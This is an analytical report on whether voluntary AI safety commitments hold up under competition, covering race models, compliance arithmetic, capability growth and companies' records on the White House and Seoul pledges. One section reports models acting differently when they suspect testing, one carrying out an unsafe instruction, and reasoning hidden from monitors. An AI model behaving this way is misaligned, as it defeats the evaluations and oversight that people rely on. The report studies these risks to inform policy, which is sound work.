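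However, a rival can gain from skipping a precaution without winning everything, since a few months' lead may bring in valuable customers. Customers also find it hard to reward safety they can't see, because a model that would help a terrorist build a weapon may write code just as well as a safer one. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms leads them to put more into speed and less into safety. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI would on average leave them worse off.

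One objection to the third premise is that a catastrophe could kill the developers too, and that investors, in standard economic theory, usually wait when a project is extremely uncertain. Yet Tan points out in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China are speeding up their AI investment while acknowledging that it could end in global catastrophe. A company can lose no more than it is worth, but the harm to the public can exceed that. Jones (2025) estimates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year of American output per head, so a project that exposed every American to that risk would cost them more than the country produces in a year. An attack that misused AI could also kill many people and leave the developer unharmed.

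Competition is only part of the reason developers take such risks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience for profit, harm that falls on others, and competition with rivals. A developer with no rivals could still be impatient, and the public would still bear most of the harm.

The fourth premise is the hardest to dispute for a true catastrophe, because a million deaths would be a $10 trillion loss at the value per life Jones uses. A government could make companies pay earlier, through compulsory insurance or fines for near misses, but those would be binding rules, which most supporters of the argument want.

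The fifth premise is false as it stands. A commenter on the Center for AI Safety article, who had studied voluntary commitments in other industries, wrote that a company that breaks one risks damage to its reputation, claims over deceptive promises, and lawsuits for misleading shareholders. Large organisations also find it hard to dismantle teams and procedures they have set up. The commenter agreed that pledges were not enough but thought that dismissing them would discourage companies from making better ones.

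Supporters of the argument can accept all this and use a weaker premise, that guidance changes the payoffs too little. The penalty for breaking a pledge does not automatically grow with the profit from breaking it, and a company can often avoid the penalty by rewriting the pledge first. Whether guidance changes the payoffs enough depends on how large the other payoffs are. This is easier to see in a model.

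Even if voluntary rules do fail under competition, governments may not step in, because they compete too. Chesterman writes in Just Security that most states worry more about regulating AI too much than too little, because they fear driving innovation elsewhere.

### A model of the race

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, built a simple model of two teams racing to dominate some field with AI. The first team to complete a fixed number of development steps wins a prize, *B*, which the teams share if they finish together. A team can play SAFE, which means taking precautions and moving at normal speed, or UNSAFE, which means cutting corners and moving *s* times as fast. A team that always cuts corners has a probability *p_r* of losing everything in a disaster, a risk it can avoid by always playing SAFE.

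The teams also earn a little from the market at each step, and precautions cost a little. In a short race, these sums hardly matter because the prize is so much larger. In one set of simulations, the prize was 10,000, while each of the 100 steps brought in 4 for the teams to share and precautions cost 1.

Han and colleagues average each team's payoff over the length of its race, so a team that finishes in two-thirds of the time earns the prize at 1.5 times the normal rate. Suppose that cutting corners makes a team 1.5 times as fast and brings a 60% chance of disaster. A team that cuts corners against a safe rival wins the whole prize, 1.5 times as fast, but keeps it only 40% of the time. That is worth 1.5 × 0.4 = 60% of the prize. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

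| One team's choice | Payoff if its rival plays safe | Payoff if its rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Play safe | 50% of the prize | 0 |
| Cut corners | 60% of the prize | 30% of the prize |

The teams face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by cutting corners, whatever its rival does, but if both cut corners, each gets 30% of the prize instead of the 50% it would get if neither did.

Two calculations give the range of risks over which the teams' interests conflict in this way. If both play safe, each gets *B*/2. If both cut corners, each gets *s*(1 − *p_r*)*B*/2. Both are therefore better off safe when *s*(1 − *p_r*) is less than 1, which means:

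*p_r* > 1 − 1/*s*

The other calculation shows which behaviour spreads. Han and colleagues imagine a large population of teams that tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. In such a population, the strategy that does better against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals is the more likely to take over. Adding up its payoffs against one rival of each kind, a safe team gets *B*/2 + 0. An unsafe team gets *s*(1 − *p_r*)*B* from the safe rival and half as much from the unsafe one, or 3*s*(1 − *p_r*)*B*/2 in total. Safe play therefore spreads only when 3*s*(1 − *p_r*) is less than 1:

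*p_r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

If cutting corners makes a team *s* times as fast, then for risks between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), both teams would be better off playing safe, but unsafe play wins. This range is about 33% to 78% when *s* is 1.5, and about 67% to 89% when *s* is 3.

The band is narrower at the higher speed, but a faster race is not safer. In the model, unsafe development is better for both teams whenever the chance of disaster is below the band. At three times the normal speed, that includes chances of up to two in three, a risk few people outside the race would accept.

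The cost of precautions appears in neither formula, because in a short race the lost time matters far more than the money. A government that paid for all the precautions would not change the band. The risk of being caught also has little effect. Han and colleagues included a chance that outsiders discover a team's unsafe work, which makes the team lose its market income for that step or, in another version, for many later steps. Neither version changed the result for short races, because the team could still win the prize. Similarly, a scandal that drives away some customers may do little to deter a developer that expects a far larger reward for finishing first.

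A threat to retaliate fails in a short race for a similar reason. A team could start safe and then copy its rival's previous move, but a rival that was unsafe from the start would already be ahead after the first step, and both would then move at the same speed.

Guidance might work better in the upper part of the band. Suppose the chance of disaster in the example is 70% instead of 60%. Cutting corners against a safe rival now brings 45% of the prize, while playing safe brings 50%. Each team would rather play safe if it could trust the other to do the same, but would still cut corners if it could not. This holds from a disaster chance of 1 − 1/(2*s), or 67% in the example, to the top of the band. In this range, a pledge that outsiders can check might be enough, because it gives each team the reassurance it needs. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* disputes the common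 description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, and that description is wrong in this range.

At the 60% risk, reassurance would not be enough, because each team would still gain 10% of the prize by breaking its promise to a safe rival. The penalty for breaking it would have to be at least that large.

### Harm to people outside the race

The model includes only the effects on the two teams. In an extension, Han and colleagues let a disaster also destroy some or all of the safe rival's earnings. The band for short races stayed the same, because a safe team that has lost the race has almost no earnings to destroy.

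Counting harm to the public does change it. Suppose that a disaster costs outsiders *h* times the value of the prize, and average this loss over the race in the same way as the prize. Safe development is then better for society as a whole when:

*p_r* > (1 − 1/*s*)/(1 + *h*)

If *s* is 1.5 and outsiders lose nine times the value of the prize, the bottom of the band falls from 33% to about 3%. The top stays at 78% because the teams' payoffs, and therefore their behavior, have not changed. The conflict now runs from 3% to 78%, and it is between the teams and the public as well as between the teams.

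Nine times the prize is far too low an estimate of the loss from a catastrophe. Suppose the prize is worth $10 trillion and a disaster would kill everyone in the United States, about 340 million people. At $10 million a life, the value Jones's figure implies, the deaths would cost roughly 340 times the prize, and the bottom of the band would be about 0.1%. The public would also gain from successful AI, through better medicine for example, and would lose something by waiting for it. But even if those gains were worth nine times the prize, the bottom would rise only to about 1%.

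### Commitments with sanctions

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds pledges to the model. Before a race, each team can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. A team that commits and then cuts corners suffers a penalty that slows it down. Either its rival imposes the penalty, losing some speed itself, or an outside institution does. A team that never committed may cut corners without penalty.

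The teams in the simulations could therefore refuse to commit, commit and keep their word, or commit and cheat. Some that kept their word also punished cheats. Han and colleagues set the speed advantage at 1.5 and tried a penalty that took 1 off a cheat's speed and 0.3 off the punisher's. At low risk, most teams openly refused to commit and cut corners. At medium risk, most committed, played safe and punished cheats. At high risk, most played safe without needing a commitment. In each case, this behaviour brought the teams the highest joint payoff.

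Penalties for all unsafe development did worse at low risk, which is the basis of the over-regulation objection. With a 10% chance of disaster, two teams that cut corners each get 67.5% of the prize, compared with 50% if both play safe. A penalty that forced them to be safe would reduce each team's payoff by about a quarter. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only dangerous work, but it would have to know the risk and the speed advantage in advance. Han and colleagues add that strict regulation can favour large companies over start-ups. A later overview, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022), compares both kinds of penalty with no penalties. Both reduce unsafe play in the range of risk where it harms the teams, but only penalties for broken commitments leave low-risk work alone.

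However, the result gives little support to pure guidance, because the pledge is binding on teams that choose to make it. It works because breaking it reliably leaves a team worse off. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some teams began to promise safety and then cut corners. Refusing to pledge also leaves a team worse off in the band, because committed teams cut corners when they meet a rival that has refused. At the 60% risk, two committed teams get 50% of the prize each, while a team that refuses ends up in an unsafe race worth 30%.

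The result also does not show that penalties should always be optional. Han and his colleagues call unsafe development harmless or beneficial at low risk because they count only the teams' payoffs. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% and a disaster would kill millions. Two teams that cut corners each get 60% of the prize, compared with 50% if they play safe, so neither would join a voluntary scheme, however strict its penalties. Such a scheme can resolve the conflict between the teams, but not their conflict with the public.

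The over-regulation objection is therefore much stronger for ordinary AI products than for catastrophic risk. Penalizing every shortcut may well do more harm than good when a failed product mainly hurts the company that made it, but almost no shortcut is harmless enough to exempt when a failure could kill millions of people outside the company. A regulator still has to distinguish these cases, though compulsory rules for only the most capable models would leave most of the industry free to experiment.

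### Assumptions about the race

The main version of the model has two teams, but there are at least five frontier developers. Han and colleagues extend it to *N* teams by replacing the 3 in the upper threshold with *N* × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*). With a speed advantage of 1.5, going from two teams to five raises the upper threshold from 78% to 94% and leaves the lower one at 33%. With more teams in a race, it is more likely that at least one cuts corners and wins. The 2021 paper tests pledges only between two teams. A pledge that takes effect only if everybody agrees may be much harder to reach among five.

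In a long race, the final prize is distant, so income along the way matters more and teams have time to retaliate. With the market income and precaution cost used in the simulations, and no detection of unsafe work, safety is better for both teams when the risk is above 50%, but teams that start safe and then copy their rivals can beat unsafe teams when it is above 25%. Between those figures, the teams are more cautious than their joint profits would justify, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging them to take risks. Again, this advice does not account for the public. Frontier AI has features of both short and long races, since developers already earn money from their models but may expect a much larger reward for reaching the most powerful systems first.

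A more serious problem is that nobody knows the chance of disaster. Han and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer voluntary commitments, because a regulator can let the teams decide whether their work is dangerous enough to need a commitment. But the teams may misjudge the risk too. A team that puts it at 20% when it is 60% will refuse to commit and will cut corners. The model also assumes that safe development carries no risk, but a developer could follow every known precaution and still build a system it cannot control.

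People may not respond to risk as the model predicts, even when they know what the risk is. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a similar game online in pairs. A safe move took a player one step forward and an unsafe move one and a half steps. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it. The player in front at the end won a prize. A winner who had made unsafe moves could lose all their earnings, and the maximum risk of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

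In the original model, 60% falls inside the band and 90% falls above it at this speed advantage, so players should have played much more safely at 90%. The experiment found no significant difference between the two groups. Its payoffs differed from the original model's, but an analysis of the experimental game also favoured safe play at 90%. Players' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either.

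In an experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players responded to their rivals' behaviour. In one analysis, when the players were level and a player had just made a safe move, the odds that the player's next move would be unsafe were about 80% higher if the rival had made an unsafe move. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. The researchers found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so the findings need to be replicated, and online volunteers may not behave like the heads of AI companies. If the patterns hold among developers, one company's visible carelessness could spread to the others, even if each faces a large risk itself.

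### When rivals restrain each other

The best formal reply to the argument is *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyze when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. They model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady, slower pace. When the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm that falls behind still has profits to protect, unlike the losing team in a short race.

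The outcome depends on how the risk compares with the profit from racing. In the simplest version, the risk is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own development at full speed raises its profits, *β* the rate at which its rival's development lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. If the risk is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, they can, and it is no longer stable for both to race regardless of what happens. Between these two values, either racing or a joint slowdown can last.

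Suppose, for illustration, that full-speed development raises a firm's profits by 40% a year, its rival's development lowers them by 30%, and safety research moves at half of full speed. The thresholds are then roughly 5% and 20% a year. At a 10% annual risk of disaster, both firms would prefer to slow down together, but neither can bring this about alone. In one example with different figures, Fudenberg and Koh calculate that a leader who slows down against a rival that always races earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

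Guidance could matter a great deal between the thresholds. If both firms promise to slow down and each can see that the other has done so, each has a reason to keep its promise, because the other can start racing again if it cheats. That threat is weaker if a firm can develop a more capable model in secret and build up a lead before its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh find that in this middle range a slowdown lasts only if cheating is detected quickly enough, and they suggest embedded evaluators as a way to shorten the delay. When risk is high, a slowdown can survive any delay in detection, and when risk is low, it fails even if the delay is short.

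So competition does not always defeat voluntary restraint, but the firms in this model hold back only to protect their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that slowing down would be easier if firms also cared about losses to society. With the invented figures, a 1% annual chance of a disaster that killed everyone would be well below the lower threshold, so both firms would keep racing.

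## How rising capabilities raise the level of compliance needed

Suppose a developer promises to test whether each new model can help people make biological weapons, then releases one untested because a rival is about to launch. The broken promise probably harms nobody if the model gives little more help than a search engine, but it might lead to millions of deaths if the model could guide a novice through each step of making a pathogen. A level of compliance that was good enough for weak models may therefore be far too low for strong ones.

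### The arithmetic of lapses

Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose there are six developers, and each follows an important safety rule 90% of the time, so that it has a 10% chance of a serious lapse in any year. Let *h* be the chance that a lapse ends in catastrophe. The six average 0.6 lapses a year between them, so the yearly risk of catastrophe is about:

6 × 10% × *h* = 0.6*h*

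When *h* is 0.1%, the yearly risk is about 0.06%. If more capable models raise *h* to 5%, the risk rises to about 3%, even though no developer has become less careful. Over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 0.6% in the first case and 26% in the second.

To bring the yearly risk back to 0.06% at the higher *h*, the developers would have to cut their lapses fifty-fold, which means complying 99.8% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for values in between.

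| Chance that a lapse ends in catastrophe (*h*) | Yearly risk at 90% compliance | Compliance needed for a yearly risk of 0.06% | Average time between lapses, across all six, at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 90% | 20 months |
| 0.5% | 0.3% | 98% | 8 years |
| 1% | 0.6% | 99% | 17 years |
| 5% | 3% | 99.8% | 83 years |

The 0.06% figure is only a baseline for comparison. If the catastrophe killed a million people, that risk would mean an average of 600 deaths a year, which many people would not accept.

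One careless developer can keep the risk high even when the others almost always comply. If five developers comply 99.8% of the time and the sixth stays at 90%, the yearly risk at an *h* of 5% is about 0.55%, nine times the baseline. Guidance has the least influence on that sixth developer, which can ignore the rule or decline to sign up to it.

A clean record would not prove that compliance was high enough either. If all six complied 98% of the time, the risk would be ten times the baseline, but there would still be a 55% chance of five years without a single lapse.

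The calculation treats all lapses as equally dangerous, which they aren't, and *h* also depends on what other safeguards remain when one rule fails. Whether the lapses are independent matters less. If competition pushed all six developers into lapses in the same years, the risk at an *h* of 5% would be about 2.6% instead of 3%.

### When nobody can correct the rule afterwards

Older industries became safer by learning from accidents, but an irreversible catastrophe might not allow that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) makes this point when comparing the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies with risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

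A safety programme can start at 90% compliance and improve as each lapse exposes a weakness, provided people can recover from the harm. If they cannot, the programme has to be good enough before the first catastrophe. Its rules also have to cover the right danger from the start, because even perfect compliance does not protect people from a danger the rules overlook.

Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve company frameworks scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. All scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, which is the greatest probability and severity of harm that the company will accept. Without a defined tolerance, nobody can work out how much compliance is enough, since the 99.8% in the last calculation depended on a target of 0.06%.

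Some lapses are irreversible even if no catastrophe follows at once. When thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, the developer cannot undo the theft. The danger from the stolen copy can grow for years as people build better tools around it, and a stricter security rule adopted after the theft would not secure that copy.

### How fast capabilities outgrow the rules

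The best-known measure of how fast AI capabilities are rising comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed at about half of the software tasks that take an expert two hours. Longer tasks matter for catastrophic risk because a serious attack takes many steps, and a model that can handle only short tasks needs a skilled person to connect them.

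*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR's update of 20 November 2026 put the horizon of recent models at about a working week, with a doubling every 3.6 months. In a year, the horizon would grow a little over threefold at the older rate and tenfold at the newer one.

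The companies that signed the White House Accord have four months from signing, until 31 January 2027, to set minimum internal standards. On the newer trend, the length of task that models can complete more than doubles in that time. At that rate, a law that took 18 months to draft and pass would take effect when models could handle tasks 32 times as long as when drafting began. Congress has not settled what such a law would contain. In early December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) described several bills and drafts in circulation but no consensus on the core ideas, or on whether federal rules should override state rules.

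Slow lawmaking is also an argument for guidance, because a company can rewrite its own policy in a week, though it can weaken the policy just as quickly.

AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. They estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but called that share very uncertain, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually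 slow.

OpenAI's figures are more modest. The company found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its AI agents complete on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

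The strongest criticism of the time horizon is that real work is messier than a benchmark. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to calculate the length of real task that AI completes 80% of the time. He got about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks were 33 to 41 times as long. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* objected in May that a 50% success rate does not measure reliability.

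These objections are less reassuring about misuse than about job loss. An employer can't use an assistant that fails half the time, but a criminal who can retry without being caught needs only one success. Low reliability protects better when a failed attempt would expose the attacker or use up scarce materials.

### Less reliable tests

Safety frameworks usually require stronger precautions once a model reaches a certain level of capability, so they depend on measuring that level. Testers can do this only if they have some tasks that the model fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and that METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. If a rule had required stricter security above 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether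 it applied to the model.

METR has since added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Timing experts on week-long tasks is slow and expensive, and more open-ended work is harder to mark.

Anthropic ran into a similar problem with its own threshold. In its August public risk report, it stated that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it called an overall speed-up of more than a factor of two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though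 METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. When both readings are plausible, a developer that benefits from continuing has a reason to choose the lower one.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested. In an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased its covert behaviour, while adding reasoning that it was being tested reduced it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) treats this as direct evidence that awareness of being tested changes safety results.

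*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that gives models hazardous tasks both in chat and while controlling a robot, found a similar pattern. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes when it showed suspicion that it was being tested, and in 39% when it didn't. If those rates held generally, a test that the model always recognised would miss more than a third of its unsafe behaviour. But the comparison doesn't prove that suspicion made the model safer, since the tasks that looked most like tests may have differed in other ways. In one episode the model guessed that it was in a simulation and might be supposed to refuse, but it carried out the unsafe instruction anyway.

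Researchers know about these suspicions because many models write out their reasoning before they act. A reasoning monitor is a person or program that reads this text for signs of deception or dangerous plans. It is useful only if the text is available and reflects what drives the model's behaviour. *SayDo* could not draw firm conclusions about the GPT models because they returned their reasoning too rarely. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 returned summaries with no sign of suspicion, but a summary can leave out what a monitor needs.

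Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing". Her institute campaigns for compulsory audits, so she has a stake in the claim, but the missing reasoning in the robot tests illustrates part of the problem.

Weaker monitoring increases the risk even if compliance stays the same. In the invented case with an *h* of 5% and 90% compliance, the yearly risk is about 0.3% if monitors catch nine in ten lapses in time to prevent harm, and 1.5% if they catch only half.

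### Danger before release

A model can cause harm before its release, while only its developer has it. During training and testing, developers give models tools and sometimes access to networks, and the break-in at Hugging Face began in an internal test. Someone can also steal a model before any customer has used it.

Developers also use their newest models in their own research. The models behind the speed-up at Anthropic were unreleased, and The Indian Express lists three whose training finished between July and October 2026. Anthropic had earlier estimated the speed-up at 1.7 times in a system card. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. Staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because the answers came from informal polls and one person's gain doesn't speed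 up the whole company by the same amount.

A model that helps build its successor could pass on a flaw or, if its aims conflict with its developer's, sabotage the safety work. Faster research inside the company also leaves outsiders less time to notice a new danger. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR agreed that the risk from the models in question was very low, but it judged the report's evidence inadequate and agreed only because it had other evidence.

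A rule that takes effect at release doesn't cover what happens before then. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring frameworks that also cover internal use. But outsiders still have trouble checking what happens before release, because they may not know that a model in training exists.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and The Indian Express report that Anthropic invited METR to assess the acceleration, refused a small number of its requests for data, and then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration could help other developers go faster and so increase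 the risk. That is a reasonable argument against publication, but not against showing the evidence to a regulator that can keep it secret.

### Reasons the risk may rise less

More capable models could also make a lapse less dangerous. Defenders can use them to find and fix software vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them, and auditors can use them to read far more records than people could. If such defences halved *h*, they would halve the risk in the example without any change in compliance.

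How soon this help comes depends on the kind of work. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, compared with 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. But watching a training run for technical faults is much easier than catching a model that is trying to deceive its overseers. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI may therefore improve defences such as software repair well before it can help decide which dangers to test for.

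Visible danger may also make developers more careful. At OpenAI, recorded hours of work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, and growth picked up after the company responded to the Hugging Face break-in. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that firms may hold back to protect their own profits. But a 77% increase in hours may reduce lapses by much less than the fifty-fold cut in the example. Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment also suggested that greater danger does not always make people more careful.

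Nobody knows how high *h* is now or how quickly it will rise, and forecasts differ widely. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AI improving AI, in 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that a disaster will kill very large numbers of people within six months. Mother Jones, which quotes both, reports that even most people who worry about such risks expect them to be a few years away. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects full automation sooner than he did before, but thinks a shortage of computing power could still slow progress after that.

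This disagreement doesn't justify planning for the low figure. Suppose there is a 90% chance that *h* stays at 0.1% and a 10% chance that it reaches 5%. The average is 0.59%, so the expected yearly risk at 90% compliance is about 0.35%, roughly six times the 0.06% baseline. To return to the baseline, the six developers would have to comply about 98.3% of the time. There is a 90% chance that 90% compliance would turn out to be enough, but the developers have to choose their precautions before they know.

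## How AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

Nobody knows how often AI developers break their own safety rules, because no outsider observes them closely enough to count. Researchers have instead scored how firmly the companies word their promises and what they publish about them. Events have also tested some promises, especially in the summer and autumn of 2026, after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers.

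### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, the Biden administration secured eight commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models in search of weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about dangers, protect their models' weights from theft and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, report on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

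In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a passage of the original text. A company earned a point only if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the passage described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

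The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had joined only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%.

These averages say little about catastrophic risk, because they give a promise to educate students the same standing as a promise to stop thieves. The companies did best on labelling AI-generated content, with 92%, but half of them made no audio or image models and so received the points automatically. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, or 23% if Palantir deserves the full marks it has in one of the paper's tables but not in the text. Four of the commitments bear closely on catastrophe, and four frontier developers had signed them:

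| Commitment | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | All 16 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
| Sharing information | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 53% |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 23% |

OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to document red-teaming for every danger on the White House list, which ranged from biological weapons to models that copy themselves. They were also the only two with agreements that let the US government's AI Safety Institute test their models directly.

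However, the scores measure disclosure, and a company can keep a promise without telling anyone. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Meta's zero for security therefore doesn't mean that it failed to protect its model weights, and a company has good reason not to publish security details that could help attackers. But Wang and colleagues point out that, for each security question, at least one company had publicly disclosed enough to satisfy it, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping attackers.

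Much of the White House text, such as the promise to work on "protecting children", was too vague to test, so the researchers were also generous here and gave a point for any reasonable step in the right direction. Meta earned that point for working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms hides some child abuse. The researchers were stricter when Meta claimed to have shared information by publishing it, because the commitment to share information had to mean more than the separate commitment to report publicly.

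The scores also don't show what the companies would have done without the pledge. All 16 described their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway to attract customers. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%, although both groups had at least 15 months to comply. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, this pledge attracted careful companies, whereas Responsible Care attracted the heavier polluters. Joining either one may not have changed what a company did.

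A score of 53% is therefore better evidence about monitoring than about compliance. It is not a compliance rate, so it isn't comparable with the 90% or 99.8% in the earlier arithmetic of lapses. More than a year after most of the companies had signed, researchers who searched hundreds of documents still could not verify compliance with about half of the commitments. The White House had created no way to check. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report after six months on what they have done for each commitment and what they changed because of it.

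### The Seoul commitments

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies that had published one by December 2025. The other eight had not kept this promise, although it is the easiest of all the promises to check. Stelling and colleagues name six of them, including Mistral of France and Zhipu of China. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all published frameworks, so companies at the frontier were more likely to sign and keep the pledge than those behind them.

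Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the French non-profit SaferAI, scored the content of the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from other high-risk industries. They scored each framework on every criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment), and weighted the criteria by importance. The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Cohere, a Canadian company, came last with 8%.

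Those low scores are measured against a benchmark from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies have already written. A company that adopted the best provision from any of the 12 companies for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

Companies have the most room to improve by copying one another in governance, including who makes decisions, who checks them and who may object. A framework that combined the best existing governance provisions would score 75%, but the median score was 20%. Banks have long had risk officers and internal auditors, so AI companies don't need to invent these roles. Seven of the 12 frameworks had no provision for internal audit, and most had none for a senior risk officer. In risk analysis, the best provisions combined would score only 39%, probably because nobody yet has good methods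 for estimating how dangerous a model is.

Safeguards against loss of control scored worst among the precautions, with a median of 6%. Most companies described research they hoped to do rather than measures they would apply. That may be an honest account of the science, but no one can yet hold a company to a safeguard it only hopes to develop.

Like the White House scores, SaferAI's scores measure documents, so a careless company with a detailed framework would outscore a careful one with a short framework. The criteria also cover whether a company promises an outside audit, for example, but not whether the auditor would be any good. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%, though SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasons for every score.

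### Discretion and weakened promises

Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they describe pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can decide against one and still keep its word. The companies were clearer about procedure, and ten of the 12 scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether a model may go ahead. But executives usually make the final decision. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership responsible for all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

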